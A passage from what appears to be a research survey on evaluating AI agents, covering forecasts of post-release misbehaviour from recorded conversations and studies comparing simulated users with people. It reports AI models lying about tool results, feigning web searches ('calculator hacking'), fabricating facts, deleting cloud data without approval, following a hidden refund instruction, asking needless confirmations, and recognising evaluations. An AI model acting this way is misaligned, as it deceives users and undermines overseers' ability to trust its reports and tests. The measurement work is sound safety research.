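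Resampling avoids hints, but resampling a harmless step can also change the outcome. Shah gives the example of a support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a confirmation. The tool call only carries out the earlier decision. Resampling the harmless lookup can prevent the refund because the agent then makes every later choice again, including the bad one. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which resampling still reliably changes the outcome.

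When a run fails only because two mistakes occurred together, correcting either one would save it, so testing each step separately assigns the full blame to both. Shah divides the blame using Shapley values, which average a step's contribution over the possible combinations of other steps held fixed. In a synthetic example with two equally responsible steps, those steps scored 0.44 and 0.45, and a third step scored about zero. Shah validated the method only on synthetic examples, so its accuracy on real agents is unknown.

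When evaluators can't restore an intermediate state, they can randomize during the original runs instead. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) did this in the τ-bench shop in *Knowing When to Intervene*. They randomly chose whether a reviewer checked each eligible tool call the agent proposed before it ran. Comparing reviewed with unreviewed calls showed that review improved task success for several groups of order-handling calls. This method estimates the average effect of reviewing each kind of step, which helps a company decide what to review, but it can't identify the cause of a particular failure.

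### When the prefix no longer fits

After one of the agent's messages is edited, the user's recorded reply may no longer fit. Reusing that reply could make a helpful edit look useless, so the simulated user has to write a new one.

Rerunning from an intermediate step is easy with the simplest simulated users, which need only their prompt and the conversation so far. If the simulated user has an agenda or checklist, the evaluator must have saved its state at each step. In the telecom test, the evaluator also needs the state of the user's mock phone.

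Recordings of real customers don't include their private goals. At the time of the keyboard exchange, Rossi hadn't yet mentioned the thermostat. A simulator given only the conversation up to that point would have no reason to bring it up, so a rerun could look successful even though the agent had done only half the task. The evaluator can reconstruct the goal from the full transcript, but a customer who gave up early may never have revealed all of it.

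Outside services cause a different problem, because *AgentRewind* restores only the agent's workspace folder and can't undo network requests or changes in other systems. If the agent emailed a customer before step t, that email stays in the customer's inbox, and rerunning the prefix would send a second one. Li and colleagues avoid such effects by using a frozen copy of the package index and replaying recorded web responses. They exclude any task that makes a request with no matching record, so the remaining sample underrepresents work that depends on changing outside services, a kind of work many deployed agents do. A model could imitate the missing response instead, but it might invent a result.

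If the rerun uses a different model, that model receives its predecessor's messages as if they were its own, including plans it might never have made and mistakes it might have avoided. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues that moved identical wrong claims from a model's own reasoning into messages from a user, a tool or a memory. The models then explicitly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often. The new model may therefore fail to correct an inherited mistake that it would have corrected in a message from another source.

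The new model may also recognize that it didn't write the earlier steps. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that post-trained models recognize and react to their own text. In one test, researchers told a Llama model there was a 50% chance that they had written the start of its answer, and asked it to judge whether they had. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tests eight models by asking them after a conversation whether someone else inserted any of their earlier replies. An evaluator could ask the new model the same question about a sample of prefixes before using them. If it can identify the prefixes it didn't write, it may also suspect a test, and its behaviour from those prefixes is weaker evidence of what it would do in deployment.

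A prefix can read naturally and still be one that the new agent would seldom reach. Averaging over prefixes from agent A while agent B continues gives

E_{h from A}[V_B(h)],

where V_B(h) is the expected outcome when B takes over at h. This measures how well B handles the situations that A gets into. If B always collects every item before an exchange, prefixes that start after A's incomplete exchanges will make it look worse than it is. Conversely, A's careful opening questions may hide B's habit of skipping them.

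The work an agent inherits can greatly affect its performance. In ChainSWE, a test of repeated software maintenance that Pakhomov and Nijkamp review, coding agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each one from a correctly repaired codebase, but 36.5% when they inherited the code as earlier fixes had left it. An evaluator comparing two agents should therefore include prefixes from both, along with complete runs in which each agent has to deal with the consequences of its own early decisions.

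## Forecasting a new model's behaviour from recorded conversations

A company about to replace its chat model already has a huge supply of prefixes, because every conversation with the old model contains some. Williams and colleagues use such prefixes to forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release, a method they call Deployment Simulation.

### From old conversations to a forecast

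Call the old model Y and the new one X. The method has five steps.

1. The researchers draw user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with Y. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message and discard the rest.
2. X writes the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the live product.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
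4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list and freeze a grading prompt for each category. The share of replies that a grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders score real conversations with X. The researchers check whether their list missed anything important, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the numbers were.

The forecast for a category of misbehaviour c is r_c(X→Y), the rate at which X shows c when it replies to prefixes from Y. It estimates r_c(X), the rate at which X shows c in its own conversations after release.

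In chat, this simulates only one reply. If a user spent six messages planning a trip with Y and then asked about hotels, X answers only the question about hotels. The earlier replies are still Y's, and nobody simulates the user's next message. If X would slowly encourage a lonely user to depend on it, the simulation could show only one step of this, in a conversation that Y had steered until then. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and saw no meaningful improvement in their estimates. But their graders label only the final reply, so the study mostly concerns behaviour visible in one reply.

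The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations between August 2025 and March 2026, from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It leaves out business accounts, conversations with file attachments and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. GPT-5 graded the replies in 20 categories. Eleven concern content the model shouldn't produce, such as hate or help with violent crime, and the other nine include inventing facts and lying about tool results.

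The audit's one success so far is in hindsight. GPT-5.1 introduced "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. An audit of simulated GPT-5.1 replies would have found this before release. The researchers know of no other significant new kind of misalignment from this period, so the audit's miss rate is unknown.

### Predicting the direction of change

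OpenAI already tested unreleased models with Challenging Prompts, a set of real conversations that earlier models handled badly. If a new model does worse on them than its predecessor, the test predicts more misbehaviour after release.

Nine of the 20 categories have such a test, which gives 27 cases across the study's three model changes. In 13 of them, the actual rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%) and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%).

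Three of the older test's six misses were ties, all on extremism. No model gave an unsafe answer to the challenging prompts on that topic, so the test predicted no change. Failing to register a change is a real weakness, but in the other ten cases the gap in accuracy was much smaller than 92% against 54%, with the simulation right nine times and the older test seven. Over all 27 cases, including those where the rate hardly moved, the simulation was right in 20 and the older test in 16.

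Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes for only one release, GPT-5.4, which accounts for four of the 13 cases. They worked out the forecasts for the other nine retrospectively.

### Against a forecast of no change

The simplest way to forecast a rate is to assume that it will stay where it is. This turned out to be hard to beat. For GPT-5.4, Deployment Simulation came closer than this no-change forecast in only 11 of the 20 categories, and its average score was slightly worse. These are some of the rates per 100,000 replies:

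| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

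The first row shows the method at its best, since a no-change forecast would have missed a threefold rise in lying about tools. The last row shows the worst error, where the researchers forecast that calculator hacking would nearly disappear, but it tripled, to 21 times the predicted rate.

The score behind the overall comparison is the negative log-likelihood per reply,

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N,

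where p is the forecast rate and K is the number of flagged replies among the N sampled after release. A lower score is better. Being wrong by a factor of two costs about a hundred times as much for a behaviour that occurs 300 times per 100,000 replies as for one that occurs three times, so a few common categories decide the average. Without fabricated facts, the simulation would have come out ahead. Without lying about tools, it would have lost by much more.

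The simulation had the smaller multiplicative error in eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the nine whose rate changed less. But a company can't know before release which categories will change by that much.

Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between forecast and actual rates over three releases. The correlation is high partly because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation with the actual rates of about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for the previous model's rates. Both were typically off by a similar amount, with a median factor of about 1.5.

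The researchers registered their first set of forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out, and a revised set on April 20, after making the simulation more realistic. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. They then found two mistakes, both of which had favoured their method. One was a bug in the Challenging Prompts forecasts, and the other was a rate for fabricated facts miscopied as 74 instead of 267.7. Correcting both raised the p-value for beating the no-change forecast from 0.20 to 0.66, and the one for beating Challenging Prompts from 0.006 to 0.047. The researchers don't treat the second result as confirmatory, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

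### Separating the environment from the old prefixes

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the live one, or because people talk to the new model differently from how they talked to the old one. To separate these two sources of error, Williams and colleagues waited until people's conversations with GPT-5.4 had been recorded, then ran the model on those as well.

- Comparing r(5.4→5.4) with r(5.4) gives the environment error. The model and the prefixes are the same, so only the surrounding software and tools can differ.
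- Comparing r(5.4→5.2) with r(5.4→5.4) gives the prefix error. The model and the environment are the same, but the first set of prefixes comes from GPT-5.2.

On a logarithmic scale, the two add up to the full error:

log [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4)] = log [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)] + log [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)].

The two errors can also cancel out. If the environment made a behaviour half as common as in real use and the old prefixes made it 1.8 times as common, the forecast would be only 10% too low and would look very accurate by luck.

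The environment caused most of the largest errors, including most of the error for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the live product, a problem they have since fixed. This is encouraging because a company can fix its software more easily than it can predict what its users will ask.

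Using newer prefixes might reduce the other error. Rates often varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. OpenAI also changed the system prompt and other settings during these periods, so changing user behaviour may not explain all of this variation.

### The forecasts in later system cards

Publishing forecasts is most useful if the company later publishes how they turned out, and OpenAI has done little of this so far. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) explains that the simulation had changed too much since the GPT-5.5 card to compare that card's forecasts fairly with the actual rates. OpenAI promises to prioritize such checks in future cards.

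The July card includes two partial checks. OpenAI ran GPT-5.5 on its own prefixes, as in the environment test above, and the simulated rates differed from the real ones by a median factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. For coding agents used inside the company, the simulation predicted that seriously objectionable actions, such as deleting cloud data without approval, would be more frequent with GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models. Monitoring of real internal use then found increases "of similar magnitude". This result is the closest to a confirmed forecast, but the card gives no figures for the comparison. Some of the prefixes also came from employees' sessions with a nearly finished version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the simulation used more information than a forecast made only from the old model's sessions.

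The card's forecasts for ChatGPT are based on comparing two simulated rates, r(5.6→5.5) and r(5.5→5.5). If a flaw in the environment distorts both rates by the same factor, the distortion cancels, but it won't if the two models react differently to the flaw, for example because one uses the browser more. OpenAI forecast 40% more disallowed sexual content, about 30% fewer false claims of having completed a task, and no calculator hacking. The last forecast deserves some caution after the earlier miss.

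OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) applies the method to 54,218 internal coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The card's forecasting section covers only coding inside OpenAI and doesn't compare the July forecasts for ChatGPT with what happened.

An August update to the GPT-5.6 models shows why such checks matter. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports tests in which adversarial simulated users talked with the models about self-harm. Of the updated GPT-5.6 Sol's replies, 90.1% were acceptable, down from 96.7% for the model it replaced in ChatGPT. Experiments with real users showed no increase in bad replies. The two results don't contradict each other, because the simulated users were deliberately difficult, but the simulated decline would have been a poor forecast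 of behaviour with real users.

### Whether the model can tell

Because the prefixes are real, a model has less reason to suspect a test. Williams and colleagues measured this suspicion in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether a given trajectory came from a test, searched the acting model's reasoning for statements that somebody was testing its alignment, and searched the same reasoning for any thoughts about oversight or grading.

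| Measure | Real ChatGPT traffic | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| Detector classifies the trajectory as a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasoning about oversight | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |

OpenAI reports that the detector's figure for simulated traffic was 5.1%. All three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real traffic. The traditional tests included mathematics competitions and coding problems that ask for a file called `solution.py`, and the detector relied largely on obvious signs like these. Most of its false alarms in real traffic came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

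In a chat, everything except the last reply comes from a real conversation, so one would expect close agreement with real traffic. Coding sessions are a harder test because a model has to imitate some of the tools. In the simulation for the GPT-6 Astra card, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of trajectories and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions. Several other models had produced those sessions, and Astra's reasoning may mention such suspicions more often in real use too. When OpenAI removed every task where either model's reasoning mentioned being evaluated, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Suspicions that didn't appear in the reasoning could still have affected the result.

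### Forecasts from public conversations

Because outside auditors have no access to ChatGPT's logs, Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset collected in 2023 and 2024 by giving people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing their chats. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. They also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

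An auditor also usually can't read a model's full reasoning, which the graders for misaligned behaviour rely on. Without it, the average error in those categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although the difference could be due to chance.

These results can suggest where a model might have a problem, but they are too rough to show whether one model is slightly safer than another. WildChat also consists of conversations with OpenAI's older models, so it may work less well for another company's products.

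### Rare harms and new features

Like ordinary test runs, Deployment Simulation usually misses very rare harms. OpenAI puts the detection limit of its experiments at about one case in 200,000 messages.

The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has a higher detection limit. For GPT-5.4, the researchers concluded that no new kind had occurred more often than about once in 35,000 conversations. At that rate, their sample of 700,000 would contain 20 cases on average, and almost certainly at least ten. The conclusion depends on the audit never missing a behaviour that appears at least ten times, which a single past success can't establish.

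Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for it afterwards. If p(h) is the share of real traffic with prefix h and q(h) is its share of the skewed sample, the corrected rate is

(1/n) Σᵢ [p(hᵢ)/q(hᵢ)] · 1{reply i is harmful}.

If 90% of the cases of a failure come from 1% of conversations, and a classifier can pick out that 1%, an evaluator who draws half the sample from it will see about 45 times as many cases as in a random sample of the same size. To correct for the oversampling, the evaluator counts each case from the 1% as a fiftieth of a case. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations would turn up four or five times in a skewed sample of one million, whereas a random sample of that size would have only about a 10% chance of including it. The correction requires p(h)/q(h), the ratio of a conversation's probability in real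 use to its probability in the skewed sample. The company knows this ratio for recorded conversations, but an auditor like Petri can't make the correction for its invented scenarios. The method fails if the classifier misses the dangerous conversations.

Reweighting can't add prefixes that are missing from the logs. If a new version of a chat product can send email from the user's account and earlier versions couldn't, the old logs contain no conversations with that ability, and the forecast for email misuse will be zero however the new model behaves. A much more capable model may also attract new uses without any change to the product. The releases in the study followed each other within months and worked in similar ways, so its results are little evidence of how well forecasts work after bigger changes. For these cases, evaluators have to invent the scenarios.

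### Letting the user respond to a new agent

Recorded sessions can also support whole new episodes, if something replaces the user's later messages. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) do this for coding agents in *SWE-Together*. They started with 11,260 public recordings of people working with such agents and produced 109 tasks, fewer than 1% of the sessions. Each session needed several real user messages, a public code repository that they could restore to its starting state, and a code change that they could check locally. They dropped sessions whose main purpose depended on live services or private credentials, and those in which the user had written most of the final code.

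For each task, a language model extracts what the original user wanted and what prompted each of their later messages. The new agent receives the original first request. After each of its turns, the simulated user reads a summary of what the agent did and wrote, along with the changes to the code, and decides whether to respond. The simulated user stays silent by default, but it can ask a question, redirect the agent, add a requirement or ask the agent to look at something outside the code.

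In the example of the program that exports dates a day early, the original developer might have written "look at the timezone code instead" after the first agent edited the wrong file. If the new agent goes straight to the timezone code, the simulated user has no reason to send that message.

A judge model scores the final code against a weighted list of goals that it wrote before any agent ran, and a run passes if it scores at least 0.85. Seven agents each attempted every task twice. The last column counts each correction by the simulated user as 1 and each gentler nudge as 0.2.

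| Agent | Runs passed | Tasks passed both times | Corrections per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 52% | 1.38 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 48% | 1.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 46% | 1.59 |
| GLM-5.2 | 55% | 42% | 1.53 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52% | 35% | 1.54 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48% | 29% | 1.76 |
| MiniMax-2.7 | 40% | 26% | 2.17 |

Agents that passed more often generally needed fewer corrections, with a correlation of −0.92. Some of this correlation is nearly automatic, because an agent's mistakes give the user something to correct. The pattern does not hold in the middle of the table, where both GLM models passed less often than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 but needed slightly fewer corrections.

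The recorded solutions passed only about 78% of the time. About a third of the goals they missed concerned the process, such as explaining the cause of a bug before fixing it, which finished code can't show. Such goals also lower every agent's score, so the pass rates are better for comparing agents than for judging how much of a developer's work an agent can do.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether people could tell simulated users from real ones. Four people saw pairs of trajectories, one with the real user and one with the simulated user, and picked the simulated one as real in 46% of 312 judgements. The 95% interval, from 40.5% to 51.6%, includes the 50% expected from guessing, but the interval is probably somewhat too narrow because the judgements cover only 52 tasks. Unlike a real user, the simulated user can't interrupt the agent mid-turn, edit files or see the screen. The selection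 of tasks also favours users with clear goals.

The two methods suit different questions. At its actual rate of 35 per 100,000 replies, calculator hacking would probably not appear in any of the 218 runs that each agent completed in *SWE-Together*. Deployment Simulation can't show whether an agent recovers after a user corrects it, because it stops before the user answers.

*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) directly tests whether a simulated user of this kind responds to what a new agent does. Recorded sessions were replayed with agents told either to avoid or to repeat the actions the original user had objected to. The agents that avoided them won 66.3% of the comparisons, so the simulated user reacts to the difference, though far from every time. In a separate study, 16 people had their own past sessions replayed with other models, and 14 changed their ranking of the models.

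## Comparing simulated users with people on the same agent tasks

The most direct way to check a simulated user is to replace it with a person, keep the agent, tasks and scoring the same, and compare the results. Two research teams did this with τ-bench in 2026. They measured outcome calibration, which is whether an agent succeeds and fails with simulated users as it does with people, and fidelity, which is how closely the simulated users behave like people.

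An evaluator might use simulated episodes to predict an agent's success rate, rank several agents, or find out why an agent fails. A simulator can be good enough for one of these purposes and misleading for another.

### Eighteen tasks in the shop

For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri and colleagues recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to talk to a shop agent built on GPT-4o. They first ran all 115 shop tasks five times, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the customer. They then grouped the tasks into six difficulty levels by the number of successful runs, from zero to five, and chose three tasks from each level. Their example from the 80% level (four of five runs succeeded) is a variant of Yusuf Rossi's exchange. It replaces his name with a user ID, omits the phrase "detail-oriented", and has participants start by giving an email address so that the agent can find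 the account.

Each participant did two harder and two easier tasks. Most groups had about 40 participants. The researchers grouped American participants by three age ranges and two dialects, recruiting white speakers of Standard American English (SAE) and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Participants in the other countries were all between 18 and 34.

To measure outcome calibration, Seshadri and colleagues adapted a standard measure called expected calibration error:

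ECE = Σᵢ wᵢ |sᵢ(people) − sᵢ(simulated)|.

Here sᵢ is the agent's success rate at difficulty level i, and wᵢ is the share of the participants' conversations at that level. An ECE of 0 means the agent did equally well with people and simulated users at every level.

For American participants, the ECE was 15.1 percentage points, although the overall success rates differed by only 4.8 points. The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with these participants and 50% of the time with simulated users. The 50% follows from taking equal numbers of tasks from the six levels. The ECE is larger because differences in opposite directions don't cancel. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks where it never succeeded in simulation, but with only 39.0% on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%.

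| Participants | Agent's success | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| SAE, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| AAVE, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The difference between the two dialect groups remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It grew from 8 points among the youngest participants to 19 among the oldest, although only 22 AAVE speakers were 55 or over. Race and dialect varied together in this sample, so the researchers couldn't tell whether race, dialect or some other difference between the groups was responsible. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

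There was only one set of simulated runs, so every group was compared with the same simulated average. That average, 50%, is almost exactly right for SAE speakers but more than ten points too high for AAVE speakers.

The same study includes the swap of customer models described earlier, which moved the agent's score across all 115 tasks by up to nearly nine points. Averaged over three runs, the agent scored 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The gap between the lowest and highest scores is about three times its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance. But it is the largest of the six differences between pairs of models, so a typical swap would change the score less.

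### Chance in the difficulty levels

The most surprising result is the 30.8% success rate on tasks that never succeeded in simulation. This is partly because five runs are too few to establish that a task is impossible. If a task's true success rate with the simulator is 20%, all five runs fail with probability 0.8⁵, or about a third. The hardest level will therefore include some tasks that failed all five runs by chance, and these will seem easier when retried with either a person or the same simulator.

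A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the true success rates of the shop's tasks are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A task that succeeded in k of five runs then has an expected true rate of

(k + 1)/7,

which is 14% for k = 0. If people had behaved exactly like the simulator, the agent would have succeeded with about 14% of them at the hardest level. Chance in the five runs therefore explains about 14 of the 31 points, or a little under half. An even spread is only an assumption, but a spread fitted to GPT-4o's success rate and pass^8 in the original shop gives almost the same answer, 13%.

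The remaining 17 points are harder to interpret because the level has only three tasks. Their average true rate could easily be 7 points above or below the expected 14%, so the observed rate is a little more than two standard deviations away. The difference is probably real, but testing more tasks could change the estimate of its size a lot.

At the 60% level, the formula gives 57%, so the same effect explains only about 3 of the 21 points by which simulation overestimated success. Random variation in which three tasks were drawn has a larger effect there, with a standard deviation of about 10 points.

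Chance also inflates the ECE, because absolute differences can't cancel. Under the same assumptions, the expected ECE would be around 10 points even if people and simulated users were interchangeable. The ECE of 11.7 for SAE speakers is barely above that, and the 15.1 for all American participants is only moderate evidence of miscalibration. The 20.3 for AAVE speakers is harder to attribute to chance. The difference in success between the dialect groups doesn't have this problem, because both groups did the same tasks and the comparison doesn't use the simulated runs.

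Seshadri and colleagues also reran the 18 tasks with a prompt that told the simulated customer to be less polite. Eleven tasks moved to a different level, about as many as would be expected to differ between two sets of five runs with the same prompt. The researchers took the moves as a sign that difficulty is sensitive to the prompt, but they could be chance. The new prompt also lowered the ECE by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers and raised it by 2.4 for SAE speakers, which could be chance too. To remove the bias, the researchers could use one set of simulated runs to choose the levels and a fresh set to compare with people.

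### The whole benchmark with 451 people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, Zhou and colleagues ran a newer agent, GPT-5.2, on all 165 shop and airline tasks from the original τ-bench. They recruited 451 people in the United States, in three batches, so that three people attempted each task. They then ran 31 language models as simulated users on the same tasks with the same agent.

The agent succeeded with 63.6% of people. It did better with most general-purpose models as the customer, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time. Although 77.8% is the highest of 31 results, the 14-point gap is far too large for chance alone. The agent succeeded less often than with people when the customer was one of four models that other researchers had trained specifically to imitate users or characters. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to poor instruction-following, since those models also resembled people less.

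To compare behaviour, the researchers counted features of the users' messages, such as the share containing a polite phrase. If M is the model's value for a feature and H is the value for people, the similarity score is

100 × 2 min(M, H)/(M + H).

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, for a score of about 48. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's, for a score of about 7. The researchers averaged these scores within four groups: communication style (D1), how users share information (D2), how they express doubt and ask questions (D3), and language associated with reacting to errors (D4).

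The User-Sim Index (USI) combines these with two other measures:

USI = [D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100(1 − ECE) + Eval]/6.

Here ECE runs from 0 to 1, and Eval measures how closely a model's ratings of a conversation match people's ratings. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of any simulator, at 76.0, while comparing the batches of people with one another gave an index of 92.7.

| User | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 | Eval | ECE | USI |
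|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, other batches | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 0.081 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 0.119 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 72.1 | 0.172 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 0.096 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 72.7 | 0.081 | 60.3 |

The gap between 76.0 and 92.7 comes mostly from style and ratings. Communication style accounts for 42% of DeepSeek's shortfall, and outcome calibration for only 4%. Style includes how often a customer uses dashes, which is a good way to identify a language model but is unlikely to affect whether an agent exchanges the right keyboard.

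Claude 3.7 Sonnet has one of the lowest indices of any general-purpose model, but its ECE is as low as the ECE between batches of people. Gemini 2.5 Flash's ECE is nearly as low, at 0.086. For an evaluator who only wants a realistic success rate, the ECE is a better guide than the index. The ECE is also more reliable here than in the study of 18 tasks, because Zhou and colleagues set each task's difficulty from the average over all the simulators, whereas that study used five runs of one simulator.

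### How the simulated customers differed

In one shop task, a customer called Daiki Johnson wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name, a postcode and, if possible, an order number, the person playing him wrote "Daiki Johnson 80273". After the lookup failed, the person tried again with a user ID and later answered "I am not sure" when the agent asked which order it was. The conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and wrote that he didn't remember the order number. Its conversation took three turns, and it confirmed the item, the order and the payment method in one message.

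The differences in the whole sample are similar. Simulated customers tend to give more information early and to write longer, more polite messages. GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of its messages, twice as often as people. It also changed its approach in 19.1% of messages, compared with 8.4% for people, who were more likely to complain or repeat themselves.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated users create an "easy mode" for the agent. This is a plausible explanation for the higher success rates, but no experiment tested it directly by changing one behaviour at a time. The evidence about reactions to errors is the weakest, because the researchers matched words and phrases across all messages without checking whether the agent had just made a mistake. A customer who wrote "instead" in an ordinary request could count as changing approach.

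They tried to make one simulator, GPT-5 mini, behave more like a person. On 50 tasks, they told it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors.

| Measure | People | Standard prompt | Persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
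| Messages with a dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Messages changing approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| ECE | – | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| USI | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The persona prompt made the customer less polite and less likely to reveal everything at the start. But it also made the customer express too much uncertainty, and the index fell by 6.3 points. The score for error reactions accounts for 3.9 of those points. Part of this score depends on very low rates, where a small change in wording can have a large effect. For example, when people show emotion in 1.3% of messages, a simulator that does so in 0.7% scores only 70 for that feature. The worse ECE is a more serious problem for an evaluator, although with only 50 tasks, chance could have a large effect on it.

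### The reward and the customer's judgement

After each conversation, participants in the same study answered a survey about whether the agent had completed the task and how good the service was. Their answers were only weakly related to τ-bench's reward. They judged the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in a third of those with a reward of 1. They rated qualities such as efficiency and smoothness nearly the same in both groups.

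This doesn't mean that the reward is wrong in 70.6% of the cases where it is 0. A customer, like Mei Patel, may not know that the agent has failed. In other cases the reward is at fault, because Zhou and colleagues used the original tasks, many of which have faulty answer keys, particularly in the airline domain. The study doesn't separate these two explanations.

Some of the opposite cases are probably correct refusals. The survey had a separate answer for requests that the shop's or airline's policy ruled out, and 81% of the conversations with that answer received a reward of 1. An agent that correctly refuses a refund succeeds if the evaluator is measuring policy compliance, but may not if the evaluator is measuring customer satisfaction.

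A language model's survey answers can't replace people's either. On a three-point scale, GPT-5.1 rated the agent 1.11 points more human-like than people did, and it also gave higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again. Its ratings for task completion were slightly lower than people's. Adding a simulated customer's rating to the reward would therefore provide a second score, but that score would tend to overrate the agent's manner.

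### Participants were playing a part too

In both studies, participants were paid to act out a written description of a customer and had made no real purchase themselves. The studies therefore compare how people and language models behave when both are following instructions. Real customers may behave differently from either group.

In some respects, real customers should be easier to serve than study participants, because they know what they ordered and don't have to remember requirements from an instruction card. One of the 18 tasks in the first study's list of examples asks for the most expensive version of every item in an order, with the shoe size kept the same and a preference between two payment methods. If a participant forgets one of these requirements, the agent fails the test. A real customer who forgot one would presumably not care as much about it.

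In other respects, real customers should be harder to deal with than study participants. They can be vague about what they want, abandon the conversation or lose their temper over their own money. Participants have no real order at stake and are paid to finish.

Zhou and colleagues also had GPT-5 check each conversation and kept only those in which the participant had followed the role and answered the survey carefully. This filter is reasonable for removing spam, but in a check on 51 conversations it rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher considered acceptable. If the rejected participants were often terse or careless, the remaining sample is more orderly than real customers, and the measured gap in behaviour is too small.

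These objections make it unsafe to treat 63.6% as the agent's success rate with real customers. They are much weaker against the finding that results depend on whether a person or a model writes the user's messages, because both received the same tasks and the results differed.

### Levels

On τ-bench, the agent's success rate is somewhat higher with a typical simulated user than with people. The difference was about 5 points for American participants in the study of 18 tasks and reached 14 points for the most favourable simulator in the full benchmark. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* also reports that language models giving medical advice scored better with simulated users than with human participants, and that the simulated results varied less.

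The gap between simulated and human scores varies with the model that plays the user, so subtracting a fixed amount from every simulated score would not correct it. In *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) reused 483 of the human conversations from the full benchmark and found that simulators given the same plain prompt missed people's success rate by 9 to 21 points, depending on the model. In the UserProxyBench tests described earlier, which involved no people, changing the simulator moved one agent's reward by 15 points, so two simulators can differ from each other as much as a simulator differs from people.

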